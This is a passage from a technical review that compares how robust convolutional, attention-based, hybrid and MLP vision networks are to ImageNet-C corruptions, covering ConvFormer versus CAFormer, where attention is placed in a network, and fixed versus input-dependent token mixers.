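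### The gap at 384 pixels

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned every network for 30 epochs on larger images, 384 pixels wide. The gap grew in all eight pairs, averaging 5.5 without ImageNet-21K and 4.6 with it. It was widest for M36 trained on ImageNet-1K alone, where ConvFormer scored 48.4 and CAFormer 41.7.

Both networks in that pair became about a point more accurate on clean images, but on corrupted images ConvFormer-M36 got 1.9 points worse while CAFormer-M36 improved by 0.9. Most of the other pairs followed the same pattern, although the smallest ConvFormer improved slightly and the largest CAFormer without pre-training got slightly worse.

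One possible reason is that a convolution filter covers a smaller share of the grid at higher resolution, while self-attention covers the whole grid at both resolutions. The third stage has a 14-by-14 grid at 224 pixels and a 24-by-24 grid at 384, so a filter 7 tokens wide spans half the width of the first grid but less than a third of the second.

Another possible reason is that the test images were enlarged. The official ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide, so a 384-pixel test has to enlarge them, and each noisy pixel then covers about three pixels. In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) tested at 224 pixels, even when their networks had trained on larger images, to avoid distorting the corruptions. The 384-pixel results therefore show that ConvFormer copes worse with enlarged corruptions, but it may not cope worse with corruptions in photographs that were larger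 to begin with.

Other networks in the same comparison behaved similarly. At 384 pixels, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B went from 46.8 to 48.6, and the attention-based Swin-B from 54.4 to 49.4. The widening is therefore unlikely to be specific to one pair.

### Networks with equal clean accuracy

CAFormer is also 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on clean images. To allow for this, one can compare a CAFormer with a larger ConvFormer that has exactly the same clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues report three such pairs.

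| Training data and image size | ConvFormer | CAFormer | Clean accuracy of both (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 pixels | M36 | S36 | 84.5 | 46.5 and 44.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, 384 pixels | B36 | S36 | 85.7 | 48.1 and 42.7 |
| ImageNet-21K first, 384 pixels | M36 | S36 | 86.9 | 39.0 and 36.8 |

In the first match, 1.8 points of the gap remain, even though CAFormer-S36 has 39 million parameters to the convolutional model's 57 million and uses less than two thirds as much compute.

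No pair matches exactly among the pre-trained networks at 224 pixels, but a straight line between neighbouring ConvFormers gives an estimate. ConvFormer goes from 85.4% and an mCE of 41.0 (S36) to 86.1% and 38.4 (M36). At CAFormer-S36's clean accuracy of 85.8%, the line predicts

$$41.0 - \frac{85.8-85.4}{86.1-85.4}\times(41.0-38.4) \approx 39.5$$

CAFormer-S36 scores 38.5, one point better. The same calculation gives 1.2 points for S18 and 1.3 for M36. Roughly 40% of the gap remains in these three cases, and the rest is expected from a slightly better classifier.

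The full gap is the relevant figure for someone choosing between the two networks, because the swap also raised clean accuracy. To support the claim that attention makes a network more resistant to corruption specifically, and not just better in general, the smaller, adjusted gap is the one to use.

### The effect of scale and data

The swap has a modest effect compared with the other changes in the same set of results. Going from ConvFormer-S18 to ConvFormer-B36 multiplies the parameters by 3.7 and the compute by almost six, and lowers the mCE by 5.4 points. The first step, to S36, accounts for 4.6 of those points. At the smallest size, switching to attention lowers the mCE by nearly as much as doubling the compute does. At larger sizes, scaling ConvFormer further barely lowers the mCE without more data, and CAFormer-S36 is more robust than ConvFormer-B36 with about a third of the compute.

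Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helps large networks most. It lowers ConvFormer's mCE by 4.2 points at S18 and 11.3 at B36, and CAFormer's by 2.6 and 10.8. At S18, ConvFormer with this pre-training (47.5) is about as robust as CAFormer without it (47.4). At B36, pre-training lowers mCE three times as much as switching from ConvFormer to CAFormer.

The rest of the network and its training can matter more than the swap between convolution and attention. Swin-T is about the same size as CAFormer-S18 and uses attention in every block, yet its mCE in the same comparison is 62.0, compared with 47.4 for CAFormer-S18. The 14.6-point difference is more than three times the effect of the swap at that size. ConvFormer-S18, which has no attention, is ten points better than Swin-T.

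### What changed along with the mixer

The most serious confound is the optimiser. Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer with AdamW, but trained CAFormer with LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches, at twice the learning rate. They used LAMB because CAFormer was slightly less accurate with AdamW at their batch size of 4,096 images.

The difference in optimiser could plausibly account for part of the gap, but the published results don't show how much. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, training ResNet-50 with AdamW instead of momentum-SGD raised its average corruption error by 2.4 points, which is about three points of mCE. A similar increase for ConvFormer would explain most of the gap. The effect may be smaller here, though, because LAMB and AdamW are much more alike than AdamW and momentum-SGD, and ResNet-50 was developed with SGD.

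Giving both networks the same optimiser could handicap one of them, as Pinto and colleagues warn. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026) retrained ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 with the optimiser settings they had chosen for their own networks. CAFormer's clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while ConvFormer's fell to about 6%. A fair test would tune each optimiser for each network and report the corruption error of all four combinations.

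The other differences in training are small. The three larger CAFormers used dropout in the classifier head when training on ImageNet-1K, and the ConvFormers did not. Neither S18 network used it, yet the gap between them is the largest of the eight, so head dropout can't be the main cause of the gaps.

ConvFormer's mixer doubles the channels, applies an activation function, and then applies a depthwise filter. Replacing it with attention removes all three steps, so the mixers also differ in more than how their weights are set. Each Robust-ResNet block was deliberately cut to a single activation function, so removing one here might affect robustness, although it is hard to guess by how much.

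CAFormer's attention also spans the whole image, whereas ConvFormer's filter is local. CAFormer's advantage could therefore come from this wider reach or from input-dependent mixing, in which the network computes the mixing weights from each image. Results from networks with very large fixed filters suggest that reach alone can help considerably. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) found that RepLKNet-31B, whose filters are up to 31 tokens wide, did at least as well as the much larger ViT-L on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Testing a ConvFormer with filters of that size in its last two stages would better separate the two explanations.

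Yu and colleagues report one training run per network, without a spread over random seeds. Chance is still a poor explanation for the overall result, because if the two mixers were equally robust, CAFormer would win all eight separately trained pairs only once in 256 tries. The individual gaps are less certain, and the difference between the gap of 2.4 for S36 and 3.9 for M36 may be due to chance. The optimiser could also explain the consistent wins, since it differed in the same way in every pair.

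Even if none of these confounds mattered, the swap would only measure the effect of attention on coarse grids, after two stages of convolution.

### Retests of the public models

The weights of all these networks are available in sail-sg's *metaformer* repository, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements with their own test pipelines. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos include both families in their ImageNet-C comparison, but their mCE figures are identical to the original ones and appear to be copied rather than measured again.

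*DualFormer* (Yokoi and Hotta, 2026) retested the public models, though on other kinds of difficult images. On ImageNet-A, ConvFormer-S18 reached 28.4% accuracy and CAFormer-S18 36.3%, compared with the 25.3% and 33.5% that Yu and colleagues had reported. Both scores were about three points higher, presumably because of image processing, but the gap between the models barely changed (7.9 points against 8.2). This gives some reassurance that the ImageNet-C gap would also persist under a different image-processing pipeline.

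The attention network has little or no advantage on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons. Yu and colleagues had found the two S18 networks tied at 48.7%, and in the retest CAFormer-S36 led ConvFormer-S36 by only half a point. ImageNet-A may exaggerate the benefit of attention, because its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which could put other convolutional networks at a disadvantage.

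### Turning trained convolutions into attention

An earlier experiment swapped the mixer inside networks that had already been trained. d'Ascoli and colleagues started from ResNet-RS networks, an improved version of ResNet, and replaced the 3-by-3 convolutions of the last stage with gated positional self-attention. For positions $i$ and $j$, each attention head computes the weight

$$A_{ij} = (1-g)\,\text{softmax}_j\!\left(Q_iK_j^{\top}\right) + g\,\text{softmax}_j\!\left(v^{\top}r_{ij}\right)$$

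The first term compares the content of the two tokens, as ordinary attention does. The second term uses $r_{ij}$, which depends only on their relative position. A learned gate $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. When $g$ is 1 and the second term is sharply peaked, a head copies one fixed neighbour, and nine such heads reproduce a 3-by-3 convolution exactly. d'Ascoli and colleagues copied the trained convolution filters into the heads, started them near this state and fine-tuned for 50 epochs. By the end, most heads after the first converted layer relied mainly on content.

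After fine-tuning with self-attention, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose in all six networks, from 36.8% to 48.0% in the smallest, ResNet50-RS, and from 53.9% to 59.2% in the largest, ResNet350-RS. d'Ascoli and colleagues credit self-attention with the improvement, but the fine-tuning also introduced DeiT's augmentations, the AdamW optimiser and, for every network, larger training images. They also removed a downsampling step from the last stage, which gave it a finer grid.

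They fine-tuned the original networks without attention as a control, but report only clean accuracy for it. For ResNet50-RS, fine-tuning alone raised clean accuracy from 78.8% to 80.4%, and attention added another 0.6 points. Nearly three quarters of the clean improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, and the share could be similar for corrupted images. The original network was also unusually vulnerable to corruption. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same table classifies 46.1% of corrupted images correctly, only 1.9 points fewer than the converted network. The results for the largest networks are harder to attribute to fine-tuning, which alone added just 0.1 points to the clean accuracy of ResNet350-RS. Still, the new augmentations could have improved accuracy on corrupted images without improving it on clean ones.

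### Swaps from 2025 and 2026

Attention doesn't always give higher accuracy than convolution in the same backbone on clean images. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced the self-attention in the transformers PVT and Swin with a convolutional operator called ATConv. The Swin-B version was 0.8 points more accurate than the original and more than twice as fast. CAFormer's higher clean accuracy may therefore be due as much to the limits of the plain 7-by-7 convolution it was compared with as to the strengths of attention.

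Wang, Gregory and Chrysos provide the most useful later comparison under corruption, because they built a second pair of networks on the same plan as ConvFormer and CAFormer. Their networks, called PolyNeXt, have no activation functions and are non-linear because they multiply features together. CPolyNeXt uses convolution in all four stages, and APolyNeXt uses attention in the last two. The PolyNeXt networks all seem to have been trained with the same optimiser, which would remove the main confound in the earlier pair. The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets.

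| Size | Parameters (millions) | CPolyNeXt (convolution) | APolyNeXt (attention) | Gap in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 26 and 26 | 47.9 (83.9) | 45.0 (84.3) | 2.9 |
| B | 40 and 41 | 44.5 (84.7) | 42.7 (84.9) | 1.8 |
| L | 57 and 57 | 42.5 (84.9) | 42.9 (85.2) | −0.4 |

At the two smaller sizes, attention helps somewhat less than it did in CAFormer. At the largest size, the convolutional network does as well or slightly better, even though it is less accurate on clean images. CPolyNeXt-L and APolyNeXt-B have the same clean accuracy, 84.9%, and nearly the same mCE, 42.5 and 42.7. Unlike in the ConvFormer comparison, the gap disappears when clean accuracy is equal, although the convolutional network is again larger.

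The gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer shows no trend toward closing as the models grow, so the benefit of attention does not necessarily disappear with scale. Networks of this kind may simply reach a floor when trained on ImageNet-1K alone. CAFormer-M36 and CAFormer-B36 both score 42.6, and APolyNeXt goes from 42.7 to 42.9 as it grows. If there is such a floor, CPolyNeXt-L has reached it without attention, while ConvFormer stopped improving about four points higher.

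Neither mixer in this pair is a pure example of its type. APolyNeXt's attention includes small depthwise convolutions on the queries, keys and values. CPolyNeXt filters the image twice, with a wide and a narrow filter, and multiplies the results. At position $i$, simplified to one channel per filter, the product is

$$m_i = \Big(\sum_p a_p h_{i+p}\Big)\Big(\sum_q b_q h'_{i+q}\Big) = \sum_p \Big(a_p \sum_q b_q h'_{i+q}\Big) h_{i+p}$$

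where $h$ and $h'$ are the two input channels and $a$ and $b$ are the fixed filter weights. The bracket on the right is the effective weight on neighbour $p$, and it depends on the image. This is a limited kind of input-dependent mixing. The image can strengthen or weaken the contribution of the whole neighbourhood, but it can't favour one neighbour over another, as attention can.

Convolutional networks can improve about as much without attention as they do when it is added. CPolyNeXt's mCE is 3.8, 2.6 and 4.0 points lower than that of the ConvFormer of similar size, while adding attention to those same ConvFormers lowered it by 4.3, 2.4 and 3.9 points. The multiplying mixers probably don't account for all of CPolyNeXt's gain, because putting them into CAFormer-S18 raised its clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. PolyNeXt networks are also much deeper and narrower, with up to nearly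 200 layers, and are trained with stronger regularisation. CPolyNeXt-S also uses about a quarter more compute than ConvFormer-S18.

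## Where attention layers sit in hybrid networks

CAFormer uses attention only in its last two stages, so its advantage over ConvFormer can't show whether attention would also help earlier in the network. Designers usually leave attention out of the early stages because it takes a lot of compute on high-resolution feature maps. If early attention lowered corruption error, leaving it out would save compute but reduce robustness.

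There is little evidence that using attention in the early layers makes a hybrid network more robust to image corruptions. Networks that begin with convolution are about as robust on average as networks that use attention throughout, and one set of experiments found higher corruption error with transformer blocks on fine grids. However, few of these experiments changed only the position of attention.

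### A transformer on top of a CNN

Bai and colleagues followed up their comparison of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with Hybrid-DeiT, which feeds features from ResNet-18, a small CNN, into DeiT-Mini, a transformer with about 10 million parameters. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters, nearly the sum of its two parts, so it seems to keep almost all of ResNet-18 and apply attention only after the convolutions. They trained the hybrid, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with DeiT's recipe.

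The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep their shapes but lose their original textures. Bai and colleagues show the hybrid's ImageNet-C result only as a bar in a chart and don't state a number for any gain, so their argument for attention rests on the other two tests.

The gains on those tests are also small. ResNet-50 scored 4.5% and 8.2% with DeiT's recipe, so the hybrid scored about 5.6% and 10.7%. With the best recipe Bai and colleagues found for it, ResNet-50 reached 6.3% and 10.8% without any attention. DeiT-S scored well above both, at 12.2% and 13.0%. Adding a transformer to a nearly complete CNN therefore improved robustness no more than a better training recipe did.

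Attention may come too late in such a network. *ImageNet-E* (2023) describes a similar hybrid that switches from the CNN to ViT-S earlier, after the "res_3" block of a ResNet-50 variant. This hybrid did better overall than ViT-S alone, whereas Hybrid-DeiT did worse than DeiT-S. But the two experiments used different networks, and *ImageNet-E* tests edited backgrounds and object sizes instead of corruptions.

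The converted ResNets of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which have attention only in the last stage, are also less robust to corruption than a full transformer. The smallest is 7.4 points less accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, although 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. This is weak evidence against late attention, because the ResNet was already so fragile before the conversion.

### AlterNet and the ends of stages

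Many designers put attention at the end of the whole network. BoTNet, for example, replaces convolutions in a ResNet's final stage with attention, and CoAtNet uses transformer blocks in its last two stages. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) argues that attention belongs at the end of each stage instead.

Park and Kim based this partly on a study in which they removed one layer at a time from trained networks, without retraining, and measured how much accuracy fell. In ResNet, removing a convolution did more damage at the beginning of a stage than at the end. In Swin, removing a channel MLP hurt accuracy most at the beginning of a stage, while removing an attention block hurt it most at the end. The pattern repeated from stage to stage, which suggested to them that a multi-stage network behaves like a chain of smaller networks.

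Their build-up rule turns a CNN into a hybrid called AlterNet:

1. Start at the end of the CNN and work backwards, replacing every other convolution block with an attention block.
2. When another attention block no longer improves accuracy, move to the end of an earlier stage and replace a convolution block there.
3. Give the attention blocks in later stages more heads and more channels.

Park and Kim applied the rule to a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. Attention in the last stage clearly improved accuracy. Two or more attention blocks in the third stage lowered it, but one at the end of the second stage raised it. The finished network has four attention blocks, and every stage except the first ends with one. They used six for ImageNet because they found that more attention blocks are worthwhile on larger datasets.

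*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* reports that AlterNet was more robust than the tested CNNs on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, and clearly more robust than ResNet on ImageNet-C. Both results appear only in charts. All the networks were trained with AdamW, which can make a ResNet less robust, so part of AlterNet's lead could come from a training recipe that suits attention better.

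These results support adding some attention to a CNN, but they are much weaker evidence for where to put it. The rule places each block based on clean accuracy, and Park and Kim don't report corruption results for networks with the same number of attention blocks in different places. The removal study shows which layers a trained network relies on, but a network trained with convolution in those places might have done just as well.

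AlterNet is also closer to common practice than one would expect from the argument, since it still benefited clearly from attention in the last stage. Park and Kim also found some support for convolution in early layers. In a Vision Transformer, attention in the first layers strengthened fine detail, as convolution does, while attention in later layers weakened it.

Some later designs also place attention at the ends of stages. MambaVision, which combines attention with state-space layers, does this in its last two stages. *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones* (2026) describes a version of EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, with an attention layer added after each of three stages, on grids of 28, 14 and 7 tokens a side. Each layer adds its output to the CNN's features through a gate that starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the original.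 This design would suit a test of how attention placement affects robustness to corruption, because researchers could train it with any one of the three attention layers and leave the convolutions unchanged.

### Convolution in the first two stages

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks that use their FAN block, which adds a form of attention across channels to ordinary self-attention. FAN-ViT uses these blocks throughout, while FAN-Hybrid replaces the early ones with two stages of three ConvNeXt blocks each. Zhou and colleagues chose this arrangement after observing that tokens cluster mainly in the later layers, which suggested that the early layers were extracting local patterns that convolution could handle.

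In each cell below, the figure for FAN-ViT comes before the figure for FAN-Hybrid.

| Size | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.3 and 3.5 | 79.2 and 80.1 | not given | 72.6 and 71.7 |
| Small | 5.3 and 6.7 | 82.9 and 83.5 | 47.7 and 47.8 | 77.8 and 77.5 |
| Base | 10.4 and 11.3 | 83.6 and 83.9 | 44.4 and 45.2 | 80.1 and 79.1 |
| Large | 15.8 and 16.9 | 83.9 and 84.3 | 43.3 and 43.0 | 80.7 and 81.0 |

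The two networks' mCE differs by less than a point at every size for which Zhou and colleagues report it. The hybrid is slightly more accurate on clean images, so one would expect its mCE to be slightly lower too, but at the small and base sizes it isn't. Its retention is also lower at three of the four sizes, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Early attention might therefore protect a little against corruption specifically, but differences this small could easily come from random variation in training.

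Although the averages are similar, the results differ consistently by type of corruption. At all four sizes, FAN-Hybrid is better on every kind of noise, by an average of 1.1 to 3.3 points of accuracy, but worse on pixelation, by 2.5 to 8.8 points, and on glass blur, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The choice of early layers therefore seems to affect robustness, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the corruption.

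This comparison changes more than the position of attention. FAN-Hybrid's ConvNeXt stages work on finer grids than the early blocks of FAN-ViT, which uses 16-pixel patches. Coarse patches made the Robust-ResNets more robust, so the finer grid may put FAN-Hybrid at a disadvantage that its convolutions or later attention make up for. FAN-Hybrid also uses more compute, especially at the tiny size. FAN-ViT also contains convolution, because Zhou and colleagues add a depthwise filter to the channel MLPs of the networks they compare with other designs.

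Results for other hybrids are harder to interpret because whole networks differ in many ways. MaxViT uses both convolution and attention in every stage, including the first. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023) reports that MaxViT classifies 23.3% of ImageNet-A and 47.8% of ImageNet-R correctly. CAFormer-S18 scored higher on both datasets in tests by Yu and colleagues. These scores show no advantage from MaxViT's early attention, but they come from different laboratories, and neither dataset contains artificial corruptions.

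### Moving transformer blocks to finer grids

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested position most directly in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*. They started with DeiT-Ti, a transformer with 12 blocks on a 14-by-14 grid, and moved some blocks to finer or coarser grids while keeping the total at 12.

| Blocks on 56-by-56 grid | 28-by-28 | 14-by-14 | 7-by-7 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
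| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 76.4 | 71.6 |

Starting with two attention blocks on the 28-by-28 grid made the networks less robust to corruption, raising the mCE by 5.3 points in one pair of networks and 4.6 in the other, although clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points in both. Using two more blocks on the 56-by-56 grid hardly changed the mCE, but it more than doubled the compute and took over three times as much memory. Moving two blocks to the coarsest grid, at the end of the network, lowered the mCE by 4.2 to 5.2 points.

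Mao and colleagues concluded that transformer blocks on fine grids make a network less robust. Their results support this for the block as a whole but don't show that attention is responsible, because a network that starts on a finer grid also has to cut the image into smaller patches. In an attention-free ResNet from Wang and colleagues, using 8-pixel instead of 16-pixel patches raised mCE by the equivalent of about 3.7 points, so smaller patches could explain most of DeiT-Ti's loss of robustness. Patch size doesn't explain why moving to the 56-by-56 grid did so little further harm.

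The early blocks are also narrow, with only one or two attention heads. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of heads throughout DeiT-Ti at a fixed width, mCE fell from 79.5 with one head to 72.9 with two and 67.7 with eight. Early attention might do less harm with more heads, although they would also add computation to layers that already require a lot of it.

Adding convolution to every block lowered corruption error more than any of these changes in layer position. When Mao and colleagues put a depthwise convolution into DeiT-Ti's channel MLPs, mCE fell from 71.1 to 65.0 and clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points. The convolution makes the channel MLP mix neighbouring tokens, so each block has both a local and a global token mixer. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) combines the same kind of layer with overlapping patches and a noise augmentation,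 and reports better robustness at small and base sizes than the other transformers it tested.

### Attention or convolution in the stem

Mao and colleagues also came close to swapping early attention for early convolution. They kept DeiT-Ti's 12 blocks and changed only the stem, using either a small convolutional stem from the hybrid CeiT or the stem of T2T-ViT, which applies self-attention to neighbouring parts of the image before the main blocks.

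| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patches | 72.2 | 71.1 | 7.3 | 32.6 |
| Convolution | 73.6 | 69.2 | 8.3 | 33.6 |
| Self-attention | 74.9 | 69.6 | 10.1 | 36.7 |

Both stems lowered the mCE by about the same amount, although the attention stem was 1.3 points more accurate than the convolutional one on clean images. This result is not conclusive, because the stems differ in more than their token mixers and DeiT-Ti is a very small network, but it agrees with the similar averages of FAN-ViT and FAN-Hybrid.

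Early attention did help on the other two datasets. The attention stem beat the convolutional one by 1.8 points on ImageNet-A and by 3.1 points on ImageNet-R. The network with blocks on all four grids had the highest ImageNet-A accuracy of the six, 11.2%, although its mCE was 4.7 points worse than the best.

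## Spatial MLPs, pooling and windowed attention

CAFormer's advantage over ConvFormer could come from the global reach of self-attention or from its input-dependent mixing. The two networks differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which property lowers corruption error. Other token mixers have only one of the two properties, or neither.

| | Fixed weights | Input-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|
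| Local reach | convolution, pooling | windowed attention (Swin) |
| Global reach | spatial MLP, Fourier filter | full self-attention (DeiT) |

The results on corrupted images weakly suggest that a token mixer's reach matters more for robustness than whether its weights depend on the input. Some networks with fixed mixing weights are about as robust as attention networks with similar reach, and attention over narrow windows tends to be less robust than attention over wide ones. The evidence is weak because most of these comparisons also changed the patch size, depth or training. Some convolutional networks with local filters do as well as DeiT-S, so neither long reach nor input-dependent weights are necessary.

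### The mixers as tables of weights

Most of these mixers fit one formula. If $X$ is the table of $N$ tokens, the mixer computes

$$X' = AX$$

where $A$ is an $N$-by-$N$ table of weights. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weight that token $i$ gives to every token in the image. The mixers differ mainly in where $A$ comes from.

With identity mapping, $A$ is the identity matrix, so $X' = X$ and the block mixes nothing. Frozen random mixing uses

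$$A = \text{softmax}(R)$$

where $R$ holds random numbers between 0 and 1 that training never changes, and the softmax makes each row add up to one. The exponentials of such numbers lie between 1 and 2.72, so no weight in a row can be more than 2.72 times as large as another. Every token therefore receives something close to the plain average of the whole image.

A spatial MLP learns $A$ during training and then applies the same table to every image. ResMLP uses a single learned matrix, $X' = WX$. MLP-Mixer uses two, with a non-linear function $\sigma$ between them:

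$$X' = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 X)$$

For 196 tokens, $W$ has 38,416 entries, one for every pair of positions, and all channels share them. The size of $W$ depends on the number of tokens, so the network can't process larger images without modification.

With $r = (K-1)/2$, PoolFormer's pooling over a $K$-by-$K$ neighbourhood computes, for channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$,

$$T'_{c,i,j} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{p=-r}^{r}\sum_{q=-r}^{r} T_{c,\,i+p,\,j+q} - T_{c,i,j}$$

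The standard version has $K = 3$. Full attention recomputes $A = \text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})$ for each image. Windowed attention does the same within each window and gives zero weight to tokens outside it.

### Clean accuracy with simple mixers

In 2022, Yu and colleagues put identity mapping, random mixing and pooling into the same four-stage network and trained all three versions mostly with DeiT's settings. The random-mixing version, RandFormer, used identity mapping in its first two stages. At about 31 million parameters, IdentityFormer reached 79.3% on clean ImageNet, RandFormer 79.5% and PoolFormerV2 81.6%. Across all five sizes, random mixing improved on identity mapping by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and pooling improved on it by 2.2 to 3.4. Averaging nearby tokens therefore helped more than random mixing, which is close to a uniform average over all tokens.

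Learned weights with global reach do better than random ones, but they have no clear advantage over local weights. *CycleMLP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports 80.9% accuracy with a spatial MLP and 81.6% with its own local mixer in the same network. *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports a small difference in the other direction, with 78.2% for 7-by-7 convolutions and 78.6% for filters that cover the whole grid.

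Input-dependence seems to matter more on clean images. Yu and colleagues (2021) started with a 12-million-parameter PoolFormer that had 77.2% accuracy. Replacing pooling with a one-layer spatial MLP in the last two stages raised accuracy to 77.9%, and replacing it with attention in the same stages raised accuracy to 81.0%. Both replacements have global reach, so the 3.1-point gap between them comes from input-dependence and whatever else attention adds, which here includes more parameters (16.5 million versus 12.2 million) and about 30% more compute.

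None of these numbers measures robustness. Yu and colleagues report no ImageNet-C results for IdentityFormer, RandFormer or PoolFormerV2, and their 2021 tests of PoolFormer covered classification, object detection and segmentation on ordinary images. Neither paper compares attention and pooling on corrupted images in otherwise identical networks, so neither shows whether pooling is as robust as attention.

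Clean accuracy can't replace that experiment. DeiT-S and ResNeXt-50, a CNN of similar size, both classify 79.8% of clean images correctly, but Rao and colleagues report an mCE of 54.6 for DeiT-S and 64.7 for ResNeXt-50.

### Spatial MLPs on corrupted images

Spatial MLPs seem to be more robust than a conventionally trained ResNet-50 but less robust than transformers. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found that Mixer-B/16 classified 47.0% of ImageNet-C images correctly, against 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 58.9% for ViT-B/16. The ViT had a training advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the Mixer and the ResNet were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The ViT was also five points more accurate on clean images.

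A fairer opponent for the Mixer is the DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs, since it used no extra data and has almost the same clean accuracy. The table adds ResMLP-12, whose published mCE of 66.0 converts to an average error of about 52%. (The same conversion gives 53.1% for Mixer-B/16, very close to its measured 53.0%.)

| Network | Reach and weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corruption error (%) | Retention (%) |
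|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | local, fixed | 76.1 | 60.8 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe of Bai and colleagues | local, fixed | 75.7 | 52.3 | 63 |
| Mixer-B/16 | global, fixed | 76.5 | 53.0 | 61 |
| ResMLP-12 | global, fixed | 76.6 | about 52 | about 63 |
| DeiT-S, 100 epochs | global, input-dependent | 76.8 | 48.0 | 68 |

The two spatial MLPs have error four to five points higher than DeiT-S, although all three use 16-pixel patches. They do no better than ResNet-50 trained with its best recipe, so global reach alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The Mixer's lead over the standard ResNet-50 may not come from its token mixer. Its training uses heavy image augmentation, and coarse patches alone cut the error of Wang and colleagues' ResNets by up to six points.

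These networks also differ in size, from 15 million parameters in ResMLP-12 to 59 million in Mixer-B/16, and come from different laboratories. The gap to DeiT-S suggests that input-dependence matters, but these differences could contribute to it too.

In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) tested 20 public networks and reached a less favourable conclusion about the Mixer. They concluded that Mixers do about as well as CNNs on corrupted images, and that transformers do better than both. Their "mCE" uses a third scale, which averages the errors at severities 2 and 5 without dividing by AlexNet's. Mixer-B and ResNet-50 both score 65.54 on it, while DeiT-S scores 47.79. DeiT-Ti, which has only 5 million parameters and about the same clean accuracy as Mixer-B, scores 60.08.

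Those scores probably understate how robust the Mixer is. The two Mixers and two ViTs in the study were 3.5 to 5.7 points less accurate on clean images than Benz and colleagues had found for networks with the same names, while ResNet-50 was within 0.1 points. A preprocessing error would explain this pattern, because Google's ViT and Mixer models expect a different pixel scaling from ResNet-50 and DeiT. The wrong scaling would also amplify noise, as Kim and colleagues showed for a Vision Transformer. If the study made this error, the tie between Mixer-B and ResNet-50 is an artefact of the test, and so is part of DeiT-Ti's lead over Mixer-B.

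Published scores for the Mixer also vary widely for other reasons. Chen and colleagues list an mCE of 78.8 for an MLP-Mixer of unstated size, worse than ResNet-50's 76.7. Benz and colleagues report 67.4 for Mixer-B/16 and 75.8 for Mixer-L/16. The larger Mixer is also less accurate on clean images (71.8% against 76.5%), which suggests that ImageNet alone is too small to train it well.

Another spatial MLP, gMLP-S, multiplies its tokens by the output of a spatial layer, so its mixing depends partly on the image. Its accuracy on clean images is 79.6%, nearly that of DeiT-S. Chen and colleagues report corruption errors, relative to AlexNet, of 52.5 for gMLP-S and 46.4 for DeiT-S on impulse noise, and 43.6 and 42.3 on changed contrast. Two corruption types are weak evidence of its average error, but these results give no sign that making the mixing partly dependent on the image closes the gap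 with DeiT-S.

### A fixed filter over the whole image

GFNet (Rao et al.) is strong evidence that fixed weights are not why spatial MLPs fall short of DeiT-S, because GFNet's weights are also fixed and it matches DeiT-S.

GFNet mixes tokens with a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which rewrites each channel's grid of values as a sum of waves, from slow variation across the image to fine detail. The network multiplies each wave by a learned number and transforms the result back:

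$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(G \odot \mathcal{F}(X)\big)$$

Here $G$ holds the learned numbers and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. This is mathematically the same as a depthwise convolution with a filter as large as the grid. On a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, with filter weights $g$,

$$T'_{c,i,j} = \sum_{p=0}^{H-1}\sum_{q=0}^{W-1} g_{c,p,q}\;T_{c,\,(i-p)\bmod H,\,(j-q)\bmod W}$$

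The remainders (mod) make the filter wrap around, so a token at the left edge also receives information from the right edge. Every token can receive information from every other token in a single layer, and the weights are the same for every image.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFNet-S | 25 | 4.5 | 80.1 | 53.8 | 14.3 |
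| DeiT-S | 22 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 54.6 | 18.9 |
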